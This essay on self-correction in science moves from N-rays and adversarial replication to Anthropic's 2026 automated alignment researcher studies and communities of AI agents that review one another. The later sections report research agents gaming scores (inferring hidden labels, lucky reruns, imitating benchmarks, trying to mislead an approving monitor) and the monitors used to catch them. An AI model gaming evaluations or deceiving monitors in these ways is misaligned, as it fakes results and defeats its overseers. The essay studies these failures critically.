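The chemist Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, thought that scientists could recognise illusory findings by their symptoms. Langmuir's *Pathological Science* (1968) is a transcript of a talk he gave in 1953 on "the science of things that aren't so". He listed six signs:

- the size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of its supposed cause;
- the effect is close to the limit of what anyone can detect;
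- researchers claim great accuracy;
- they propose fantastic theories that contradict experience;
- they answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot;
- the share of supporters rises to about half, then falls gradually to nothing.

N-rays show most of these signs, but Langmuir discussed them as one of his examples, so the match doesn't test his list. The last sign fits poorly even for N-rays, since about 70% of the N-ray papers counted by the historian Martins were favourable.

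The later cases are a fairer test of the list, and it fits them less well. Polywater's supporters offered fantastic theories and excuses, but anyone with a microscope could see the liquid. The claim about the transporter gene was a modest extension of ordinary psychiatry, and it still has supporters after more than 20 years. Burns accepted several criticisms of CCS instead of making excuses. BICEP2 reported a strong signal that a mainstream theory had predicted.

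Some real discoveries would also look suspicious by the list's criteria. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes by measuring a change in length far smaller than the width of a proton. The effect was near the limit of detection and was reported with extraordinary accuracy, and both of these are warning signs on the list.

Diagnosing an error does not always settle the argument either. According to the Center for Inquiry (1993), Langmuir visited J. B. Rhine, who studied extrasensory perception (ESP) at Duke University, in 1934 and told him that his work had all the symptoms of pathological science. Psychologists were still publishing evidence for ESP in 2011.

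### Organised scepticism and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a more hopeful account in 1942. He included "organised scepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that scientists suspend judgement and examine claims using evidence and logic. All four cases had sceptics, but they did little good while they kept their doubts to themselves, as the French physicists who failed to find N-rays did.

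Merton's norm therefore depends on arrangements that make doubts public and give people a reason to voice them. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) similarly trace the reliability of science to criticism, replication and accountability. They point out that an AI system has no career to lose if it fabricates data.

Harry Collins, another sociologist, doubted that replication could settle a real dispute. In *Changing Order* (1985) he described a problem he called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether an effect exists, scientists need a detector that works. But if nobody has established the effect, the obvious way to test the detector is to see whether it finds the effect. Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, who from around 1969 reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Others built similar detectors and found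 nothing, but Weber could reply that theirs were not good enough.

Supporters of N-rays and of the gene hypothesis dismissed failed replications in much the same way, but in both cases researchers found ways to address this. Wood tested observers who said they saw the rays, and Culverhouse's group confirmed that its data showed effects already known. Collins had considered checks of this kind and objected that calibrating a detector on a known signal assumes that the unknown signal would behave like it. His objection is fair, but it weakens the check without making it worthless. It is strongest where no known cases resemble the one in dispute, as with the questions CCS was meant for, which are too hard for people.

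### When less communication helps

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show that it can be harmful for scientists to share every result immediately.

He begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better try it. The other two use the old treatment, which everyone already understands, so they learn nothing about the new one.

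Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each researcher thinks such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If everyone hears about both trials, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 0.66 to 0.46. All four now use the old treatment, which produces no new evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

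If the most optimistic researcher had known only about her own trial, her confidence in the new treatment would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have tried it again, giving the group another chance to find the truth.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Scientists who formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. He also tried every possible network of three to six scientists, and the networks with fewer connections were generally more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck misled only some of the scientists, and the rest kept experimenting.

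In a 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Two Australian doctors revived the theory only in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers can protect a good idea, just as poor communication can, though a group with both may take far too long to agree.

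*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the advantage of sparse networks depends on the model's settings. It appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the options. With more data, well-connected groups are about as reliable and reach the answer sooner.

The model also describes a different mistake from the one in the four cases. Zollman's scientists can get permanently stuck only by abandoning a good idea. If the new treatment is worse, those who favour it keep testing it and eventually change their minds because of the results. They can correct themselves this way because every simulated experiment is unbiased and its chance errors are independent of those in other experiments. In research on N-rays, polywater and the gene, the experiments shared a bias, so further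 work strengthened the false belief.

Less communication would not have removed that bias, and more communication helped to end the N-ray affair. But Zollman's work still shows why it is useful for some researchers to continue on a different path. The polywater laboratories would have learned more if fewer of them had followed Deryagin's directions.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Even with preregistration, people can still reject the whole experiment, as Blondlot did with the sealed boxes. In an adversarial design, believers and sceptics agree on the method and on what each possible result would mean before anyone knows the result. Culverhouse's group did this to some extent. The Transparent Psi Project, which tested a claim that most scientists consider impossible, went further.

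In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that people can sense the future. His participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer picked the correct curtain at random only after they had chosen. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.1% of 1,560 trials, against the 50% expected by chance. A later meta-analysis of 14 similar studies found a positive effect overall.

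*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a design approved by 15 researchers who believed Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. Bem took part. The panel agreed in advance when data collection would stop and approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome. The team would declare a clear result only if four statistical tests agreed. Each guess went straight into a public online archive, so nobody could quietly drop a bad session. Experimenters also had to submit a video showing that they could follow the procedure.

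Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, more than twice as many as the 14 earlier studies combined. Participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. The team calculated that this result was 72 times more likely if people were only guessing than if they could do better than chance.

The study could have missed a very small effect. In the team's simulations, when the true rate of correct guesses was 50.2%, more than half of the runs wrongly produced strong evidence of no effect. Kekecs and colleagues also acknowledged that the result does not rule out every kind of ESP. But believers had helped design the test, so they could hardly blame the result on poor design by hostile researchers.

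Even the team behind this unusually careful project misreported how it had carried out its plan. After publication, James Kennedy, who had experience auditing clinical trials, went through the records. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) confirmed his findings in a correction to their original paper. Contrary to the original paper, the software had not sent a continuous record of its changes to an outside archive. The auditor who checked the software had ties to one of the participating laboratories, because the team could not afford an independent one. At least five sessions had been restarted against instructions. These problems were unlikely to have changed the conclusion, but the team admitted that some of them could have cast doubt on a positive result.

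A second project, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025), used the same procedures and showed why one preregistered success is not enough. In its first experiment, people guessed slightly worse than chance. The researchers had not predicted this, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in a new experiment with 127,000 trials. The effect appeared again, with 49.65% correct guesses and a P value of 0.013, but it disappeared in a third experiment with 217,800 trials. A P value that low occurs about once in 77 experiments when there is no effect, so the second result was probably a fluke. As a negative control, the team also had a random generator make the guesses instead of people.

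Adversarial designs are slow. The panel's work alone took Kekecs's team about nine months, which the researchers considered too long for an ordinary study. These designs are most useful for important claims that have both committed supporters and committed opponents.

### The errors nobody has found

Historians can study only the errors that someone exposed, so the cases here show how correction happened but not how often it fails. These cases are also unusual, because the claims about N-rays, polywater and gravitational waves from the early universe were exciting enough to attract people who wanted to check them. False results that are less exciting may never be checked.

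John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, made a similar point in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012). He used "perpetuated fallacy" for a false finding that biased replications support, and "unchallenged fallacy" for one that nobody tries to replicate. He thought that together they might make up most of the evidence in several fields, including much of psychology, though this was a judgement rather than a count. The early research on the transporter gene closely fits his description of a perpetuated fallacy, but the same case shows that such a fallacy can end.

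Researchers can better estimate how common unexposed errors are by choosing published findings systematically and repeating all of them. Kekecs and colleagues describe one such project, which repeated 21 social science experiments with large samples and found 13 of the effects again. This suggests that unexposed errors are common in that field, but it does not show how many of the eight failures other scientists would eventually have noticed. The errors caught by repeating the original procedure are also mostly flukes and selective reporting, so a project like this would have confirmed polywater.

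### The checks that mattered

These checks did most of the work in the cases above:

1. Run a test for which the claim and its strongest rival predict different results. Heavy water did this for polywater, and Planck's maps at a higher frequency did it for BICEP2.
2. Try the method where the effect cannot be present. Salvioni turned off the lamp, and Roger used probes that had learned nothing.
3. Keep the person who records the result from knowing what to expect. Wood's secret substitutions worked for this reason.
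4. Confirm that the method detects something already known to exist. Without such a check, supporters can dismiss a negative result as a bad measurement.
5. Collect enough data to detect an effect of a realistic size. For the transporter gene, this meant tens of thousands of people instead of hundreds.
6. Fix the analysis before seeing the data, and report every result, including the failures.
7. Have believers and sceptics agree beforehand on the test and on what each outcome would mean.
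8. Use different instruments, materials or methods from the original study. A second telescope at the same frequency could not expose the dust.
9. Open the data and records to people who would gain from finding a mistake. Cosmologists outside the BICEP2 team corrected its argument against dust, and Kennedy found departures from the plan that the Transparent Psi Project's own auditors had not reported.

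## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research with little human help. The agents proposed methods, used them to train other models, read the scores and tried again. In both studies, they scored far higher than the human researchers. They also found ways nobody had anticipated to raise their scores, so the studies help show which checks catch an automated researcher's mistakes.

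### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), concerns how to train AI that knows more than people do, a problem we may face in the future. Researchers can study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The teacher labels examples, some of them incorrectly, and the student learns from those labels. A student that only imitates will repeat the teacher's mistakes, so a good training method would get the student to use what it already knows and do better than its teacher.

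The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. In two other tasks, they judged whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct. The researchers hid the correct labels from the agents.

They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (fully supervised student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

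The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

### Nine agents and two researchers

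Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. The researchers also gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

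The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. Two people working eight hours a day would also have worked only 112 hours in a seven-day week.

A more serious problem is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. They never saw the correct labels, but they could learn something about them from repeated scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, data that developers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore needed to be confirmed on data not used in the search.

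### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to maths and code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human score on code. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

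Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's preferences too crudely, by having it answer only "A" or "B". This explanation for the failed replication is plausible and easy to test, but it hasn't been tested yet.

Accounts of this test differ on which method failed. Anthropic says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect disappeared in production. But according to the full study, the method that failed had scored 0.78 on the chat task, compared with 0.97 for the winner. The test therefore shows that one good method did not transfer, but not whether the best one would.

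### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem it was meant to measure. Some exploited patterns in the data. In maths, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. Others trained the same model many times and kept the version that happened to score best, or worked out some hidden labels from changes in the score. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

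Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this. For example, they had balanced the correct and incorrect coding solutions at each level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer. None of the researchers predicted what the agents would do, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

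Some of these shortcuts also passed out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data. In maths, the researchers took test problems from a different competition, and in coding they used harder problems. Methods that relied on patterns in the data still did well, presumably because the new problems had the same patterns. Similarly, the Keck Array had confirmed BICEP2's signal because the same dust lay in front of both telescopes. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods from the chat task.

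Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But they could not predict the tricks, so they cannot be sure they recognised them all. The company concludes that people need to inspect automated researchers' results and methods, and that the agents must not be able to tamper with the evaluation.

Much of this gaming would count as an honest error in the sense used here. Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works, and it was cheating only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak teachers and the score did not reflect that purpose. If nobody had checked how the agent got its result, the study could have reported it as a success for weak supervision, even though no supervision was involved.

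### Contrast-Consistent Search returns

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, reused Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the technique for finding a model's beliefs that Farquhar's group and Roger had criticised in 2023. The method has four main steps:

1. It fits CCS probes to the student's activations at each layer and keeps the probe with the lowest loss.
2. CCS cannot tell which of its two answers means "true", so the method picks the reading that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
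3. It trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two chatbot replies swap places.

The last step rewards almost the same combination of consistency and confidence as the original CCS loss, so it is open to the objection from Farquhar's group that any feature can achieve a perfect result.

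The PGR addresses part of that objection because it compares the student's answers with correct labels. A student that had learned an irrelevant feature, such as whether a prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", would have scored at chance on the real task. Its PGR would have been negative, because the teacher did better than chance. A score of 0.93 shows that the whole procedure found something very close to the right labels.

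The result does not show how much CCS contributed, since the method also used the teacher's labels and combined 16 trained students. It also leaves open the objection about Alice, the invented expert whose opinions the probes identified as truth. In the chat task, the correct reply is the one labeled as preferred in the dataset, so the test could not separate truth from opinion. CCS was meant for questions that people cannot answer, so nobody can calculate a PGR for them.

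### Ten alignment failures

The August study gave agents a more practical job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey written by other Claude agents and shared a forum and a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one chip.

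The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks for each failure. They could see the names of the benchmarks and their scores, but not the test questions. The score for each benchmark resembles the PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The study combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gets an overall score of 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving on only one benchmark.

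The table shows the best method's score for each failure, taken from the charts in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
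| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
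| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of saying what is true | 26% |

These scores are proxies. The deception benchmark, for example, treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and records a lie if the model contradicts that answer under pressure, so a model that told the same lie in both situations would pass.

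### Writing the method down first

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, why it might work, and the training objective, data and settings. The agent had to cite at least five earlier works and include no results. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the score. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out a detail that others would need to repeat the work.

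This resembles the preregistration that Culverhouse's group used for the transporter gene, and it prevents the common mistake of inventing a theory to fit a result. But Culverhouse's plan fixed a single analysis whose failure would count against the hypothesis. The agents' papers made no numerical predictions, and an agent whose method failed could write another paper and try again. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, and freezing each method's description does not correct for choosing the best method.

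The system did keep a record of every attempt, including the failures. Readers of the gene literature never had such a record. In April, Wen and colleagues noted the same advantage in their agents, which recorded negative results by default.

### Tests outside the agents' search

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark, which they never showed or named to the agents. They stored it under a separate user account that the agents' account had no permission to read. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

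Some held-out benchmarks were more independent than others. The hallucination benchmark used a different dataset, but the power-seeking benchmark used other games from a collection that the agents were already optimising. A flaw common to the whole collection would therefore have affected both the optimised and held-out scores.

The next test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, trying to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is safer). Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The researchers had used the held-out benchmark, but not Petri scores, to choose among the leading methods, so the Petri results are less likely to be inflated by selection.

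The Petri results also gave a reason to distrust the top of the leaderboard. In a smaller experiment on deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The agents' progress from the middle to the top brought no detectable improvement in the audit. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or that such small models may be unable to get much safer. They tested only four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell which explanation is right.

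The most useful control experiment gave the agents only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third it did worse than the untrained model (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and found almost no average improvement on tests the agents had not optimised for. An agent can therefore follow the rules and get an excellent score with a method that fails on similar benchmarks. Separate tests showed that using several benchmarks reduced this problem.

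### What the safety training cost

A model can look safe by refusing to do anything, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models were still useful. They rejected a method if performance on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions fell so far that the new score's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old score's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass.

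Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and five of them fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each fall on its own could be noise. But if the methods had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The runs were not fully independent, since some used the same original model and all used the same questions, but the pattern still suggests that the methods made the models worse at following instructions.

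The researchers acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but cannot show that those abilities are unchanged. Anthropic was less careful in its own summary, writing that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

Excessive refusal was a bigger problem in two further experiments, in which twelve agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten safety measures at once. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests, while the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without a check for it, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring but much less helpful model.

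### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

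This is closer to what AI companies hope to do, but the evidence is weaker than for the small models because Petri, which was an independent test there, supplied both the score the agent was optimising and the final result. The agent also worked on only the ten failures being measured, while a company has to align its product in many other respects. The result shows that a weaker model can raise a stronger one's audit score with few resources, but measuring how much safer the model became would require a different audit.

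### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in the field for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on their chosen failure or a related one in the study. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

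The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents could do so more than a hundred times. This was a severe handicap because the overall score was a geometric mean, so an idea that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero even if it worked well on the others. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Chen and colleagues say they therefore do not regard the result as a direct comparison.

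Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea reached 68% on the same benchmarks, so the agents' winning methods had a much smaller lead over it.

The agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random scoring errors had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top-scoring method would, on average, look almost 8 points better than it is. Averaging several winners does not remove this bias, because each winner's score is inflated in the same way. The bias is smaller when some methods really are better than others, and it cannot explain results like those for jailbreaks, where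 the agents reached 67% and the best human idea 10%. It could explain a good part of the 14-point difference between the best methods for deception.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they did not. This suggests that human guidance adds little once the benchmarks are in place, but people had chosen those benchmarks, and whether a high score meant anything depended on their choice.

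### Five agents, one kind of method

The agents working on a given failure mostly converged on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an earlier paper by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. When they gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

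Here, every researcher sees every result, which is the risky situation in Zollman's model. But the evidence that convergence did harm is mixed. In April, agents with different starting points made much more progress. In August, the variety of ideas was unrelated to the scores, and removing the shared forum seemed to lower the scores, though Chen and colleagues ran that test only once.

They also tried accepting only methods that another AI model judged to be surprising. The agents' benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the original winner, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. At least for power seeking, the agents had first settled on a method when a safer one was available, and their benchmark scores had given no sign of this.

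### Catching the cheats

After the runs, an AI monitor checked the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods before training. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported result.

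The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Mixing in transcripts with known cheating would show how much it misses. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on reward hacking by research agents, cites evidence that existing tests may overestimate how well such monitors work, because the tests use fairly short transcripts and a narrow range of tricks. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

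Even a perfect monitor would have passed the methods that worked on only one benchmark, since they broke no rule.

### Which checks came from outside

Much of the checking in the August study relied on Claude models, and some of it on the same model that did the research.

| Check | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Approving each method's code before training | Claude Opus 4.8, which also ran the research agents |
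| Looking for cheating afterwards | Claude Sonnet 5, with Opus 4.8 confirming suspected cases |
| Running and scoring the Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Scoring the safety benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, a language model for others |
| Testing general abilities | Public tests with fixed answers or rules |
| Keeping the held-out data secret | File permissions in the operating system |

Using the same model as researcher and reviewer has some value, because a reviewer with a different task and no stake in the score may catch what the researcher missed. But if Opus 4.8 wrongly classifies a certain kind of training data as legitimate, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Sonnet 4.6 is a different model, but it is from the same company and may share some of Opus 4.8's tendencies. If Claude models generally fail to recognise a subtle kind of flattery, the research agents might not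 train it away and the auditor might not penalise it.

The public benchmarks were closer to an outside check. Other researchers had built most of them and had no stake in whether these agents succeeded, and a fixed scoring rule leaves no room for a grader's expectations. Chen and colleagues also inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. They still chose which benchmarks to use and which to hold back, so the tests were not fully independent of the study.

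In the April study, the correct labels provided an outside check on the agents' predictions, but repeated submissions weakened that check. The method failed a harder test, the transfer to Sonnet 4, which changed the model, the data and the training system at once. In both studies, the researchers learned most about the agents' mistakes by changing what they measured. Anthropic has released the code for both, so other groups can repeat the experiments with their own benchmarks and judges.

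### The change of title

The August paper's first title said that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The title of a later version dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Other wording changed in the same direction. According to the first version's summary, the methods worked while "preserving general capability", which became "largely preserving" in the later version. The later summary also describes the human researchers' proposed methods as "one-shot", which makes clear that the researchers could not revise them. Chen and colleagues' blog version has the original title but already uses "largely preserving".

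The most important change is in the description of what decides whether a method works. The first version describes it as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", and the later version as "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The later wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models scored some of them.

The main numbers, including the 39 flagged methods and the 6.4 hours, are the same in both versions. The evidence is therefore as strong as before, and it fits the narrower claim better than the broader one.

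### Why the authors think this work is safe to automate

Chen and colleagues argue that fixing known alignment failures is a comparatively safe task for AI agents, because benchmarks can show whether a fix works. They contrast it with hard-to-supervise tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on such tasks, flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass unnoticed. In April, Anthropic had similarly called weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

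Scoring prevents some serious errors. An agent with a persuasive theory and a useless method will get a low score, and when a benchmark has fixed answers, an observer's hopes can't affect the result as they did in Blondlot's experiments. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. In the April study, the people who designed the test did not foresee how agents would exploit it, although the task was simple and they had the correct answers.

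The authors acknowledge several limits. They did not check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that commercial models go through. They measured only three kinds of general ability. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the people they recruited. Their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation or hide its failed runs.

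Some dangerous behaviour may have no benchmark because it is too rare to measure or appears only in the newest models, which would leave these agents with no score to improve. Other failures may emerge only when a model works by itself for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer than the half hour of training in this study. Chen and colleagues expect that progress on such problems could be slower than progress in making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

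## Communities of AI agents that review one another

In Anthropic's two studies, people chose the benchmarks and decided which results counted. Other projects leave more of the checking to the agents and borrow features of human science, such as journals, referees and grants. Critics with a reason to look for mistakes exposed several illusory findings in human science, and these projects test whether AI agents can be such critics for one another.

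### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science took place online in October 2025. According to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, it was the first conference to welcome papers from any area of science on condition that AI did most of the work. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, describe how they chose among 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

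The AI reviewers found real faults. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. But they often disagreed about how good a paper was. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. On the papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Because the organisers averaged the three AI scores, a 6 from Gemini was enough to advance a paper that the other two had each given a 3.

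The experts read only papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so they could identify overrated papers but not good ones that the AI reviewers had rejected. Automated checks found suspect references in more than half of the submissions and attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two.

### Thirty-five laboratories of agents

In a much larger experiment, which ran for twelve weeks from mid-August 2026, 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and posted them on a shared server. The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers, led the project with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions. They published the results in November as *A Society of AI Scientists*. בליזובסקי (2026) reported in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, written for the Israeli science site Hayadan, that the studies ranged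 from machine learning to the physics of the sun and checks of medical research.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a community of AI agents that grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, did that work and reviewed one another. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Most experiments used fairly small language models that anyone can download, so other agents could check a result by running its code.

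### Corrections and negative results

Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. This is encouraging, but the count includes only errors that the agents noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed.

Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, whereas most of the early studies of genes and stress had reported positive results. Agents also cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Maier describes such habits as appearing without anyone imposing them, but the equal credit probably helped here, because it removed one of the main reasons human researchers leave negative results unpublished.

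Agents also audited finished studies by recomputing the main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In many human fields, a smaller share of claims would be reproduced. However, recomputing a finding cannot show that the experiment behind it was badly designed.

In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each paper. When they stopped during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

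- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

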